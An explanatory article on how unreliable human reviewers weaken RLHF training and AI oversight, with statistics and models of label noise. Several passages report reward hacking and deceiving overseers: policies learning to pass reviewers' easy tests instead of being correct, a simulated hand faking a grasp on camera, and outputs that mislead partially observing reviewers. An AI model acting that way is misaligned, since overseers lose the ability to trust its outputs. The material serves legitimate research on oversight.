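# Unreliable Human Review and Its Effects on RLHF and AI Oversight

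## How human judgments train and check AI systems

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training AI systems, chiefly large language models, on people's judgments of what those systems produce. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, and developers then usually train it further on example answers that people have written. Both stages teach imitation. Developers still need a way to measure how helpful or tactful a reply is, and nobody can write a formula for that. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes recorded preferences as the proxy that developers use instead. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that the second model rates highly.

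Christiano and colleagues popularised the standard form of RLHF in 2017. By 2023 it was a key part of training GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama 2-Chat, according to an early survey, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023). People also judge AI outputs outside training, when they test a finished model or decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action. Here, "reviewer" means anyone whose judgment of an output serves as a training label, an evaluation or an approval.

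### From one choice to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, works through an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on chatbot answers. Asked whether it knew who the South African president was, the model Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa as president as of its last update, added that political positions change, and suggested checking a recent source. The reviewer preferred GPT-4's answer.

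The record of that choice, called a preference label, contains the question, the two answers and which one was chosen, but not the reason. GPT-4's answer was correct (Zuma had left office in 2018), but it was also longer, more courteous and more cautious, and nobody can tell from this one label which of those qualities led to the choice. A large set of labels can separate their effects if it includes cases where the longer answer is wrong and reviewers notice the error.

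Developers ask people to compare two answers partly because this is much easier than writing an ideal one. Scores are also inconsistent, since one person may rate an answer seven out of ten and another may rate it five. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives this inconsistency as the reason for showing people two outputs and asking only which is better.

To turn choices into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assigns each answer a hidden score $r$, and it makes the chance that a reviewer prefers answer A to answer B depend only on the difference between their scores:

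$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a chance of about 73%, and a lead of three points about 95%. Adding ten points to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

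The reward model supplies these scores. Developers commonly make one by taking a pretrained language model and replacing its last layer with one that outputs a single number. They then train it to make the choices in the dataset as probable as possible. If it scores the Ramaphosa answer, which the reviewer chose, two points above the Zuma answer, it gives that choice a probability of 88%, and the training penalty (the negative logarithm of that probability) is 0.13. Had the reviewer mistakenly picked Zuma, the penalty would have been 2.13 and training would have narrowed the gap between the two scores, because it treats mistaken labels the same way as correct ones.

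The formula allows for reviewers sometimes picking the lower-scoring answer, most often when the two scores are close. Its basic form assumes that every reviewer chooses in the same way. Liu and colleagues describe a common refinement that multiplies the score difference by a reliability number for each reviewer, so that a reviewer with a reliability of zero is modeled as choosing at random. They note that this refinement is limited because the same person may be reliable on some kinds of question and much less so on others.

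In the last step the language model itself, which in this setting goes by the name of the policy, answers a fresh supply of prompts. The reward model scores each answer, and a training algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The quantity to maximise is the average score minus a penalty for drifting away from the model as it stood before this step:

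$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ the policy's answer, $\pi$ the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the earlier model, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ a measure of how much the two models' answers differ, and $\tau$ the weight of the penalty. The penalty is needed because the reward model is imperfect, and a policy trained without the penalty may find answers that score well for bad reasons. People do not need to read the answers the policy produces at this stage, which makes the method affordable. A modest set of human choices therefore governs behaviour on many prompts that no reviewer saw.

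Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the policy directly to the preference labels, without a separate reward model. This works because the best policy under the penalised objective implies the score differences, so developers can write the Bradley-Terry formula in terms of the policy's own probabilities. Training is much simpler as a result, but it depends on the labels just as much.

### What developers want, what reviewers approve, what the reward model predicts

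*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) separates three quantities that the word "reward" covers in this pipeline. The first is what developers want from an output, such as a program that works. The second is what reviewers approve, usually individually and under time pressure. The third is the reward model's prediction of what reviewers will approve, and training optimises only this prediction.

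Wen and colleagues' programming study measured how closely reviewers' verdicts matched a simulated reward and actual correctness. Each problem had an average of 34 tests, which people had designed without a time limit, and a program counted as correct if it passed them all. The reviewers, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, had ten minutes per program. A pilot study had found that they relied on simple tests of their own, about 2.4 per program. The researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they simulated one by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests. This reward correlated with the reviewers' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as strongly as one reviewer's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63). Actual correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49. In this setting, a policy could therefore gain more approval by passing easy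 tests than by being correct.

When the reward model's predictions depart from what reviewers approve, the damage is limited because people soon notice. Wen and colleagues cite a summarising system that earlier researchers had trained to maximise an automatic score called ROUGE. Its summaries scored well but were barely readable. Anyone who reads a few such outputs can see the problem and reject them.

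It is harder to notice when reviewers approve of something developers don't want, because developers usually rely on reviewers to find faults. Predicted and real approval rise together during training, which looks like success. Casper and colleagues recount an experiment, reported by Krakovna and colleagues in 2020, in which people judged flat images of a three-dimensional scene to train a simulated robotic hand to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked like a grasp to the reviewers.

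A second camera angle would have exposed the trick at once. The general remedy is a better judgment than the one the developer has been collecting. Researchers who measure reviewers' accuracy also need a better judgment, so they compare reviewers' answers with a reference answer, which may come from experts without time limits or from a full set of tests. This limits what the research can measure, since the tasks with a trustworthy reference answer tend to be the ones on which developers could manage without reviewers. Human approval may be wrong more or less often on an open-ended research plan or a long piece of legal advice than in the experiments, and it is very hard to find out which.

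### The three jobs of a reviewer

RLHF made the job of labelling training data familiar. Reviewers also evaluate finished models by grading answers, comparing a new version with the old one or trying to provoke harmful behaviour before release. Anthropic states in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model released that July, that it engages workers through data platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, so the same kind of workforce does both labelling and evaluation. Approving actions in use is the newest of the three jobs. An AI agent asks permission to run a command, edit a file or send a message, and the person who answers is usually the user, who may have had no training for it. Users sometimes label data as well. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the same model lists feedback through thumbs buttons among the ways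 a conversation can enter training.

The effect of a reviewer's mistake depends on how the judgment is used. One wrong label among many thousands hardly changes a reward model, but if most reviewers make the same mistake, the policy learns it and it affects every user. A wrong evaluation misses a fault that training has already introduced. This is especially likely when the evaluators share the labellers' blind spots, because they will then approve the behaviour that the labels taught. When a reviewer approves individual actions while the system is in use, there are no other judgments to average out an error, and a wrong approval can delete a database a second later. The main measure for this kind of review is the false approval rate, the share of wrong or harmful outputs that reviewers accept. Overall accuracy can be high even when reviewers accept many of these outputs, because most requests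 are harmless.

### How review weakens

Some errors come from haste or inattention. Casper and colleagues list waning attention, time pressure and lack of interest among the causes, and note that platforms often pay per example, which rewards rushed work. The problem mainly affects labelling, where people judge long runs of similar items. It can also affect the approval of agents' actions, because a person who sees the same kind of request dozens of times a day may stop reading them (approval fatigue).

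More time does not help a reviewer who lacks the knowledge for the task. In a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues, cited by Casper and colleagues, people checking machine-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors despite having unlimited time. This problem probably affects evaluation most, because developers test new models on the hardest work they can find. It also affects labelling in specialised subjects.

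Reviewers can also be biased towards certain outputs. Wen and colleagues cite several earlier studies suggesting that reviewers tend to approve flawed answers that are assertive, long or flattering. In an evaluation, this bias distorts the score. It does more harm in labelling, because optimisation steers the policy towards whatever reviewers favour, whereas random errors tend to cancel out over many labels.

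Reviewers may also hand the judging to an AI. In 2023, Casper and colleagues cited evidence that online workers were passing their tasks to chatbots. A label produced this way records a model's preference but is attributed to a person. Reviewers who approve an agent's actions can show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and neglect evidence against it, for instance by trusting the agent's own account of what its command will do. Reviewers may also lose skill more gradually. A programmer who has approved code for two years without writing any may miss bugs that were once obvious to them. If this happens, it should appear first among people who oversee agents at work, because they have stopped doing the work themselves.

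Casper and colleagues divide the problems of RLHF into tractable ones, which better practice within the method could address, and fundamental ones, which would need some other method. Careless mistakes are tractable, while the inability to judge difficult work and the ease with which persuasive outputs mislead people are fundamental. They call the boundary soft, and it is, because developers can pay for more careful review and, up to a point, for experts. But developers cannot hire anyone who can reliably check work beyond what any person understands.

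The list also mixes the claim that human review is weak now with the claim that it is getting weaker, and the two need separate evidence. Haste, ignorance and bias can make review weak today without making it weaker next year. Reliance on AI and loss of skill are claims about change, and only observations of comparable reviewers over time could establish them. Knowledge is relevant to both claims, because a reviewer whose knowledge stays the same will still judge less reliably if the outputs get harder to judge.

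### How much of the judging people still do

Two substitutes now share the work with human judges. With AI feedback, a model compares or grades outputs in place of a person. With automatically checkable (or "verifiable") rewards, a program runs tests on code or matches a mathematical answer against the known solution. People still contribute to frontier training. The system card for Claude Opus 5 mentions paid preference selection in the present tense, and Anthropic's training summary lists preference data from reinforcement learning among the training material, alongside synthetic data from other models. The summary does not separate people's preferences from those supplied by a model, so the human share is unknown even for this developer, and others may do things differently.

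The general shift from human to synthetic data is clearer than the exact proportions of each. Lambert judges that synthetic data has largely replaced human-written data for the example answers used in early fine-tuning. He calls the picture mixed for preference labels, because labels from models perform about as well as labels from people in academic studies, yet the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage to protect. Their behaviour is some evidence that the academic comparisons miss something, though it could also reflect habit or caution about training models on model output.

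Even when a machine does the scoring, the standard often comes from people. People designed the tests in the programming study above, so a reward that looks purely automatic carries their oversights. Much recent work uses rubrics, which are lists of criteria that an AI grader applies to an answer. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), a model writes candidate rubrics for pairs of outputs that already have a preference label, and the method revises or discards any rubric that fails to reproduce the label. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports that, for training an agent that writes research reports, rubrics from a generator trained on human preferences worked better than both general rubrics written by people and rubrics from GPT-5.

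*Rubricon* (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter model on machine-written rubrics, then tested it on new health questions using rubrics written by human experts. The model scored higher at every evaluated checkpoint than the same model trained on a rival method's rubrics. However, the same AI grader applied the rubrics in both training and testing, so part of the gain could in principle come from the model learning to write answers that this particular grader scores highly.

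Lambert says that synthetic data dominates where models are more reliable than people, while people remain essential at the frontier of capability and for establishing what counts as correct. If he is right, the judgments left to people are disproportionately the difficult ones, where they are most likely to lack the necessary knowledge. Each of these judgments may then be used to calibrate an automatic grader that repeats it many thousands of times.

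## How reliable the people giving feedback are

A simple way to check annotators, the people who label training data, is to have someone else judge the same outputs and count how often the two agree. Much of the evidence concerns HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset of about 169,000 pairs of AI conversations, where an annotator marked the better conversation in each pair. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the annotators on about 63% of comparisons, while random guessing would produce 50% agreement. The 63% figure is from 2022 and is cited in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026).

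The error rate behind that figure depends on who made the mistakes. If the researchers were always right, the annotators were wrong 37% of the time. If both groups erred independently and equally often, an error rate of about 25% in each group would explain the figure, because a mistake by either group can cause a disagreement. Wu puts the noise lower, at 10–15%, without showing the calculation. These estimates assume that every pair has a correct answer, but many pairs don't, since one careful reader may want a short reply and another a thorough one. Wu also cites a 2025 study in which preferences diverged on more than 30% of examples for systematic reasons rather than at random.

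*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a much higher estimate, putting the share of noisy labels in HH-RLHF at 39%. Cleanlab, a program that searches datasets for probable labelling errors, flagged 125,334 of 321,600 items. It usually works by training a model on part of the data, using it to predict the labels of the rest, and flagging items for which the model confidently predicts a different label.

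A flag means only that a label doesn't fit the pattern of the other labels. The annotator may have made a mistake or noticed something the model missed. A mistake that most annotators share raises no flag, because it is part of the pattern.

Another reason for caution about the 39% is that it probably reflects the format of the data at least as much as the annotators' care. The number of items is exactly twice the number of training pairs in HH-RLHF, which suggests that Pan and colleagues treated each answer separately as good or bad. But the annotators only chose the better of two answers, so a mediocre answer counts as good if the other was terrible and as bad if the other was excellent. A model that sees one answer at a time will predict many of these labels poorly, even if every choice was sound. The same method flagged 48% of SHP, another dataset of comparisons, but only 1–6% of three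 datasets with scores for individual answers.

Other estimates fall in between. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites four earlier papers for the claim that noise exceeds 20% in many preference datasets. According to *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), most RLHF papers report no agreement statistics, so their readers cannot make even a rough estimate of their own. That claim is based on the 2023 survey by Casper and colleagues and may not describe more recent papers.

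### Annotators who do not notice a swapped choice

Wu tested whether annotators notice when their choices are switched, using a technique psychologists introduced in 2005. In the original experiment, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters secretly handed them the other photograph. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, a failure psychologists call choice blindness, and many explained in detail why they had picked a face they had rejected.

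For the new version, Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each compared 20 pairs of AI answers from HH-RLHF. For ten of the pairs, participants then saw only one of the answers and had to explain in writing why it was better. In four of those ten cases, they saw the answer they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." Nothing on the page marked which answer it was.

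Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected (95% confidence interval: 86% to 94%). Of the 50 participants, 39 never objected. In one comparison, the question was why people call Lucifer the morning star. A participant chose an answer about the planet Venus, then saw the rejected answer in its place, which claimed that Lucifer is itself a planet, and praised it for giving "specific and accurate information".

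However, only 42 of the 200 explanations (21%) were clearly invented reasons based on the swapped answer. Another 69 (34.5%) described the answer the participant had originally chosen, which was no longer on the screen, and 71 (35.5%) were too vague to trace to either answer, such as "Good response. I like it". Language models sorted the explanations, with a manual check afterwards.

Some participants presumably noticed swaps that were counted as "undetected" and kept going, as one might with a website that seems to be malfunctioning. An explanation counted as a detection only if it mentioned that the answer was not the one the participant had selected, so criticising the answer was not enough. Nine participants who had not objected to a single swap described the manipulation in a questionnaire at the end.

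Because the swap came after the choice, the experiment cannot show that the choice was wrong. In an ordinary labelling job, the platform records the choice when the annotator clicks, and nobody replaces it afterwards. Professional platforms also often keep both answers in view. But the result does undermine the common-sense quality check of asking annotators to explain their choices and trusting the labels that come with sensible explanations, because people can write a sensible explanation for either answer.

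The same participants agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels on only 56.1% of comparisons. This is more direct evidence about the choices themselves, though it doesn't show whether the participants or the original labels were wrong when they differed. Based on training runs with deliberately corrupted labels, Wu argues that a developer's usual accuracy checks would barely detect this kind of instability.

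### The same person, asked twice

Asking one person the same question twice tests their consistency without the differences in taste that affect agreement between people. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for cases where one person had scored very similar material twice. They used answer scores from PRISM and ratings of how harmful a prompt is, from 0 to 100, from PluriHarms. They counted the person as inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points, which happened in 20% of the matched cases in PRISM and 36% of those in PluriHarms.

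In 44 of the PRISM cases, an annotator scored the same answer to the same prompt more than once. One annotator saw a chatbot reply to "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the annotator had no real preference and gave a score because the task required one. In another 14, the annotator seemed to have formed a preference on the spot. For example, one annotator scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, and may have found it balanced the first time and evasive the second.

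Some of the PluriHarms cases concern serious harm. Two prompts were requests, in different technical wording, for a way to raise a nuclear reactor's power while suppressing its safety systems. One annotator rated the first 100 and the second 0. Across three pairs of prompts with equivalent meaning, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

In PluriHarms, annotators who contradicted themselves less also rated prompts as more harmful, by 13 points on average, so the inconsistency did not average out. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. A developer who weights all ratings equally may therefore end up with a more permissive standard than the more consistent annotators would set.

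The steadier annotators were not necessarily right, since these ratings have no reference answer to check them against. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would produce a better reward model. Part of the pattern could come from the scale. A person who rates nearly everything between 90 and 100 can hardly be inconsistent by 15 points, so strict raters will look consistent whether or not they read carefully.

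Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators' demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural traits explained almost none of their inconsistency, so selecting annotators by these traits would probably not help much. Inconsistency also persisted among annotators who passed attention checks. Developers who want to find inconsistent annotators apparently have to repeat questions during the work itself.

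### Whether expertise removes disagreement

If careless or indifferent crowd workers caused most of the unreliability in feedback, specialists should be much more reliable. Jafari and colleagues tested this in mental health. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 answers from four language models to invented messages from users in distress, without knowing which model wrote each answer. After a 90-minute session discussing the scales and practising together, they scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight criteria.

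Agreement among the three psychiatrists was poor on all eight criteria. Jafari and colleagues measured it with the intraclass correlation, which estimates the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers rather than from the raters. The values ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and anything below 0.40 is conventionally considered poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the highest value only to 0.556.

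The statistic exaggerates how much the psychiatrists disagreed. It falls when all the answers are of similar quality, because there is little real difference to detect, and these answers mostly received respectable marks. Individual ratings deviated by only about half a point on average. Deviations were larger for answers about suicide (0.60 points), where a mistake could be fatal, than for answers about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (0.46). But answers about hallucinations produced as much disagreement as those about suicide.

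The psychiatrists agreed least on whether an answer made the AI's limits clear. One gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, including 96% of those that a more lenient colleague gave a 4. Interviews afterwards showed that the stricter psychiatrist wanted the model to state outright that it was an AI and not a professional, while the colleague was satisfied if it didn't pose as a therapist and suggested seeing one. Both standards are reasonable, but an average of the two scores represents neither.

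Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects different clinical philosophies rather than measurement error. The ratings on this criterion support that conclusion because they follow the rule the strict psychiatrist described. The case is weaker for the other criteria. Each psychiatrist rated each answer only once, so the study cannot distinguish a principled difference from the kind of instability Ghafouri and colleagues found. Wu's experiment also gives some reason to distrust explanations people give afterward.

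Asking for comparisons instead of scores would remove part of the disagreement, because a judge who marks every answer down by a point still ranks them in the same order. But if one answer is warm and the other has a disclaimer, a psychiatrist who insists on a disclaimer and one who cares most about warmth would still choose differently. The study had only three raters, all trained in the United States. It shows that expertise does not guarantee agreement, but it provides little evidence about subjects such as programming, where experts can often settle a dispute by running the code.

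### Annotators who ask a chatbot

An annotator can also use a language model instead of making the judgment themselves. In 2023, researchers studying a summarising task on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, estimated that 30–40% of workers were using language models. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites this estimate along with a 2025 study in which 34% of Prolific participants admitted to using such models for open-ended questions.

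Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had seen signs of language-model use in their data. This figure counts researchers, so it doesn't show what share of workers or answers was affected. Researchers worried about the problem were also probably more likely to respond. The true number could be higher if some researchers missed language-model use, or lower if some suspected it wrongly. The most common signs were an AI-like writing style and suspiciously fast work, neither of which proves that a worker used a model. Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used generative AI to fill in the survey.

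All of these figures concern written text, and they could overstate or understate how often annotators delegate comparisons to a chatbot. A preference label is usually a single click, so a worker who wants to save effort can guess instead of using a chatbot. But if the employer checks labels against an expert's, a chatbot's choice is more likely to pass than a guess.

A chatbot's label may be as good as a hurried person's, or better. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which models were more accurate or consistent than human annotators. But workers who consult the same model also copy the same mistakes, which then no longer cancel out when their labels are combined. The model may also defer to the worker, and will often endorse an answer the worker hints at preferring. When Wu told thirteen models that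 the answer they had rejected was much better and that they should reconsider, the typical model reversed its choice in 91% of cases.

Workers who answer by clicking leave no writing style to analyze, so Zhang and colleagues look for copying from a language model in the pattern of answers across workers. Their method needs no reference answers, but the employer must first collect a language model's answers to the same questions. The method then tests whether two workers agree more than that model's answers would explain.

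Suppose the model prefers the first answer in all 100 comparisons but is wrong in 20 of them, and two careful workers spot every error. The workers agree on all 100. If the method pairs one worker's choice on one question with the other's choice on a different question from the same 100, their choices match only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). The gap of 32 points is evidence that both workers read the questions. Two workers who copied the model would match 100% of the time whether the questions were the same or different, and two who flipped coins would match 50% of the time, so the gap would be zero in both cases.

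The method works best if the employer's model resembles the one the workers used. Zhang and colleagues tested it on two datasets of subjective labels, with five language models and simulated cheats, and it was the most robust of the methods they compared. It is suited to catching workers who answer some questions honestly and guess or copy the rest. Someone who reads every question but blends their own view with the chatbot's is much harder to catch. The score could also penalise an honest person with unusual standards. The strict psychiatrist, who rated nearly everything 2, would score close to zero, as would a worker who gave the same answer every time.

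### Checking and paying annotators

Liu, Wang and colleagues treat label quality as partly a management problem. In their model, an annotator considers some comparisons carefully and picks at random on the rest. They say the industry usually checks annotators by comparing their labels with an expert's, and argue that this works poorly for preferences because careful people can legitimately disagree.

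When people's tastes differ, agreement with an expert is a weak test of whether an annotator is careful. If 70% of people prefer the first of two answers, a careful annotator and an expert with ordinary tastes agree only 58% of the time, while someone who flips a coin agrees with the expert 50% of the time. It takes several hundred comparisons to tell the two annotators apart reliably. Liu and colleagues propose checking instead whether annotators give the same answer when a question is repeated. If careful people repeat their choice 90% of the time, about ten repeated questions will usually identify the coin-flipper. But results from PRISM and PluriHarms suggest that 90% may be too high for difficult material. A worker who copies a chatbot could also pass easily, because the chatbot tends to repeat its answers.

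The checks can also determine pay. Liu and colleagues compare a single bonus for passing a quality threshold with pay that rises steadily with measured quality. Either arrangement leaves the employer worse off than if it could observe quality perfectly. If $n$ is the number of checked labels and $\mathcal{I}$ measures how much each one reveals about quality, this shortfall shrinks in proportion to

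$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\mathcal{I}\,n\log n}} \;\text{ for the single bonus}, \qquad \frac{1}{\mathcal{I}\,n} \;\text{ for steadily rising pay.}$$

Checking 100 times as many labels cuts the shortfall by a factor of about 100 under steadily rising pay, but only by a factor of 10 to 20 under a single bonus. This result assumes that annotators weigh pay against effort and adjust how carefully they work, which exhausted or underqualified annotators may be unable to do.

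It is much less clear how suppliers such as Scale AI and Appen treat their workers. Wu's participants came from a research platform, and the other studies of annotators described here used published datasets or a few recruited experts. None measured hourly pay, the time allowed per comparison or the share of work that commercial suppliers check, so they cannot show how much working conditions explain poor labels.

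Workers on research platforms who depend on a high approval rate have good reason to choose the answer they expect the employer to want. Wu admitted only people whose previous employers had approved at least 95% of their work. Among the 44 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had seen signs of language-model use, 17 rejected submissions, 17 blocked workers and 7 withheld payment, although the evidence was usually an impression. If commercial suppliers apply similar rules, some of the agreement in their data may reflect caution rather than judgment.

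### Whether quality is falling

Most of the weaknesses described above are old. Ghafouri and colleagues trace the one they describe to a 1964 study of public opinion, in which people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Psychologists have written about choice blindness since 2005, and the 63% agreement on HH-RLHF predates ChatGPT. These findings are good evidence that human feedback has been unreliable for as long as developers have trained language models on it, but they are not evidence that it has become less reliable.

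Delegation to chatbots is the exception, because it must have grown from almost nothing within a few years, but how it has changed since 2023 is unknown. The estimate of 30–40% came from one task on one platform, the 34% is based on what workers on another platform admitted, and the 44% is based on what researchers suspected. Because these figures were obtained so differently, they can't show whether delegation rose or stayed level. If it did rise, fewer labels now record a person's judgment, but the labels overall might have become more or less accurate.

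The 63% agreement reported in 2022 is between annotators and Anthropic's researchers. Wu's 56.1% is between Prolific participants and the original annotators, on a selection of fairly short answers. The people, instructions and material all differ, and any of these could account for the seven-point gap, so the two figures don't show that annotators have got worse.

A developer could settle the matter by keeping a fixed set of comparisons and giving it to newly hired annotators every year, with the same instructions and pay. The large laboratories and their suppliers may well have such records, since they have collected preference labels for years and have a commercial interest in the labels' quality.

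## What reviewer errors do to a learned reward, in theory

Two reviewers who are each right 80% of the time can affect a reward model very differently if one makes random errors, such as clicking the wrong button when tired, and the other makes systematic errors that favour a particular kind of answer.

### Labels reversed at random

Take two answers whose true scores differ by $\Delta$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reviewer prefers the better one with probability $p = \sigma(\Delta)$. Now suppose that slips reverse a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels, whatever the answers are like. The better answer then wins either because the reviewer preferred it and the label survived, or because the reviewer preferred the other one and a slip reversed the label:

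$$\tilde p = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon$$

Subtracting one half from both sides gives $\tilde p - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)(p-\tfrac12)$. Random slips therefore pull every probability towards 50%, but not past it as long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half.

For example, a score gap of 1.5 gives $p = 0.82$. If slips reverse 20% of the labels, the better answer wins only 69% of the time, and a reward model fitted to those labels learns a gap of about 0.80. The model still scores the better answer higher, but by roughly half as much as it should.

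More labels make up for the weaker signal. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, find that a developer who corrects for the slips needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels as with clean data, where $\varepsilon$ is the share of labels that slips reverse. That is 2.8 times as many at 20% and 25 times at 40%. The factor is squared because sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels. Their proof assumes a simplified policy and training answers that cover the relevant possibilities well.

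Without a correction for reviewer error, collecting more labels makes the learned reward rank answers correctly, but the gaps between their scores stay too small, and large gaps shrink the most. With 20% of labels reversed, a true gap of 0.5 becomes 0.30 and a gap of 3 becomes 1.22. No learned gap can exceed 1.39, because even a perfect answer is labeled worse than a terrible one 20% of the time. If all gaps shrank by half, the developer could compensate by halving the penalty for drifting from the earlier model, but uneven shrinkage is harder to undo. Suppose a new style of answer is better by 0.5 points on 90% of prompts and worse by 10 points on the rest, and the policy can't tell in advance which prompts are which. The style loses 0.55 points on average, but the learned scores show a gain of about 0.13. Random reviewer error can therefore make a policy worse even when the learned reward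 ranks every pair of answers correctly.

Real reviewers probably make more mistakes on close calls than on obvious ones. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) models this by setting the chance of a correct label to $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the reward gap between the two answers and $\beta$ measures annotation quality. In its experiments, raising $\beta$ from 0.5 to 10 lowered the error rate from 38% to 5%. This kind of error does much less harm, because it multiplies every gap by the same number. A reviewer with $\beta = 0.53$ picks the better answer 69% of the time when the gap is 1.5 and over 99% of the time when it is 10. A developer can tell the two kinds of reviewer apart by including some pairs with an obvious answer.

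However, a large difference in quality doesn't always make a comparison easy. Two programs may differ only in one line that deletes the user's files. Some models therefore give each item its own difficulty, an idea that *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) traces to crowdsourcing research from 2009 and 2010. If reviewers guess on difficult pairs, the reward model learns a gap near zero for those pairs, and the policy gains little from avoiding subtle faults. The effect is worse if reviewers lean towards the faulty answer.

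### Flaws that most reviewers miss

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the problem. One answer is correct. The other contains a subtle flaw but is more confident and better written. Reviewers who spot the flaw always prefer the correct answer, and reviewers who miss it prefer the correct answer only 30% of the time. If a share $q$ of reviewers spot the flaw, the correct answer wins with probability

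$$P = q + 0.3\,(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.7\,q$$

If 40% of reviewers spot the flaw, the correct answer wins 58% of comparisons, and the reward model gives it the higher score. If only 20% spot it, the correct answer wins 44%, and the flawed answer gets the higher score. The order reverses when fewer than about 29% of reviewers spot the flaw. This threshold depends on how attractive the flawed answer is. If reviewers who miss the flaw prefer the correct answer only 10% of the time, 44% of reviewers must spot it. If those who miss it have no preference, any share above zero is enough.

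More labels make this problem worse, and so does a majority vote. The table shows how often the majority picks the correct answer.

| Reviewers voting | 40% spot the flaw | 20% spot the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 44% |
| 3 | 62% | 41% |
| 25 | 79% | 27% |
| 101 | 95% | 11% |

Majority voting amplifies whatever tendency the individual reviewers have, so it starts to fail at the same point where the learned order reverses. It works well against random slips. In the earlier example with a gap of 1.5, a majority of five reviewers is right about 95% of the time without slips, and a majority of 17 is about as accurate when slips reverse 20% of labels.

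Testing a reward model on labels kept out of training, the usual check, would not reveal the reversal. When 20% of reviewers spot the flaw, a reward model that favours the flawed answer agrees with 56% of new labels from the same reviewers, while one that favours the correct answer agrees with 44%.

A more capable reward model can reproduce reviewers' mistakes more accurately. Suppose 70% of the pairs in a dataset contain an obvious error, and reviewers prefer the correct answer in 95% of them. The other 30% contain a subtle error, and reviewers prefer the correct answer in only 44% of those. Reviewers are then right on about 80% of all pairs, so a crude reward model that can't distinguish subtle errors from obvious ones will learn to prefer correct answers. A model that can tell them apart will learn to penalise obvious errors and reward subtle ones.

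Adding a few good labels to the dataset doesn't solve the problem either. If 10,000 labels favour the correct answer 44% of the time and a developer adds 500 from experts who choose it 95% of the time, the combined figure is only 46%. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the trusted labels to measure the bias. In this example, the experts would label 500 pairs that the ordinary reviewers had also labelled. The difference of 51 percentage points between the two groups estimates the bias, and adding it to the 44% from the large dataset gives 95%.

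Xia and colleagues apply the same idea to the DPO loss. They compute the average loss on the biased labels, then subtract the average amount by which biased labels change the loss on the trusted pairs. If the answers in the two datasets come from different models, they also reweight the trusted pairs to match. They treat AI judges as the biased source and people as the trusted one, but the same algebra applies to hurried reviewers and careful experts, provided the experts can spot the flaw.

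### Reviewers who see only part of the work

A reviewer who reasons perfectly can still give misleading labels if they see only part of what the AI did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a reviewer who sees a record, such as a log file, and forms a belief about what probably happened. The reviewer values each record at the average value of the events that could have produced it, then chooses between records according to the Bradley-Terry formula. Lang and colleagues call this assumption optimistic because real people are less consistent.

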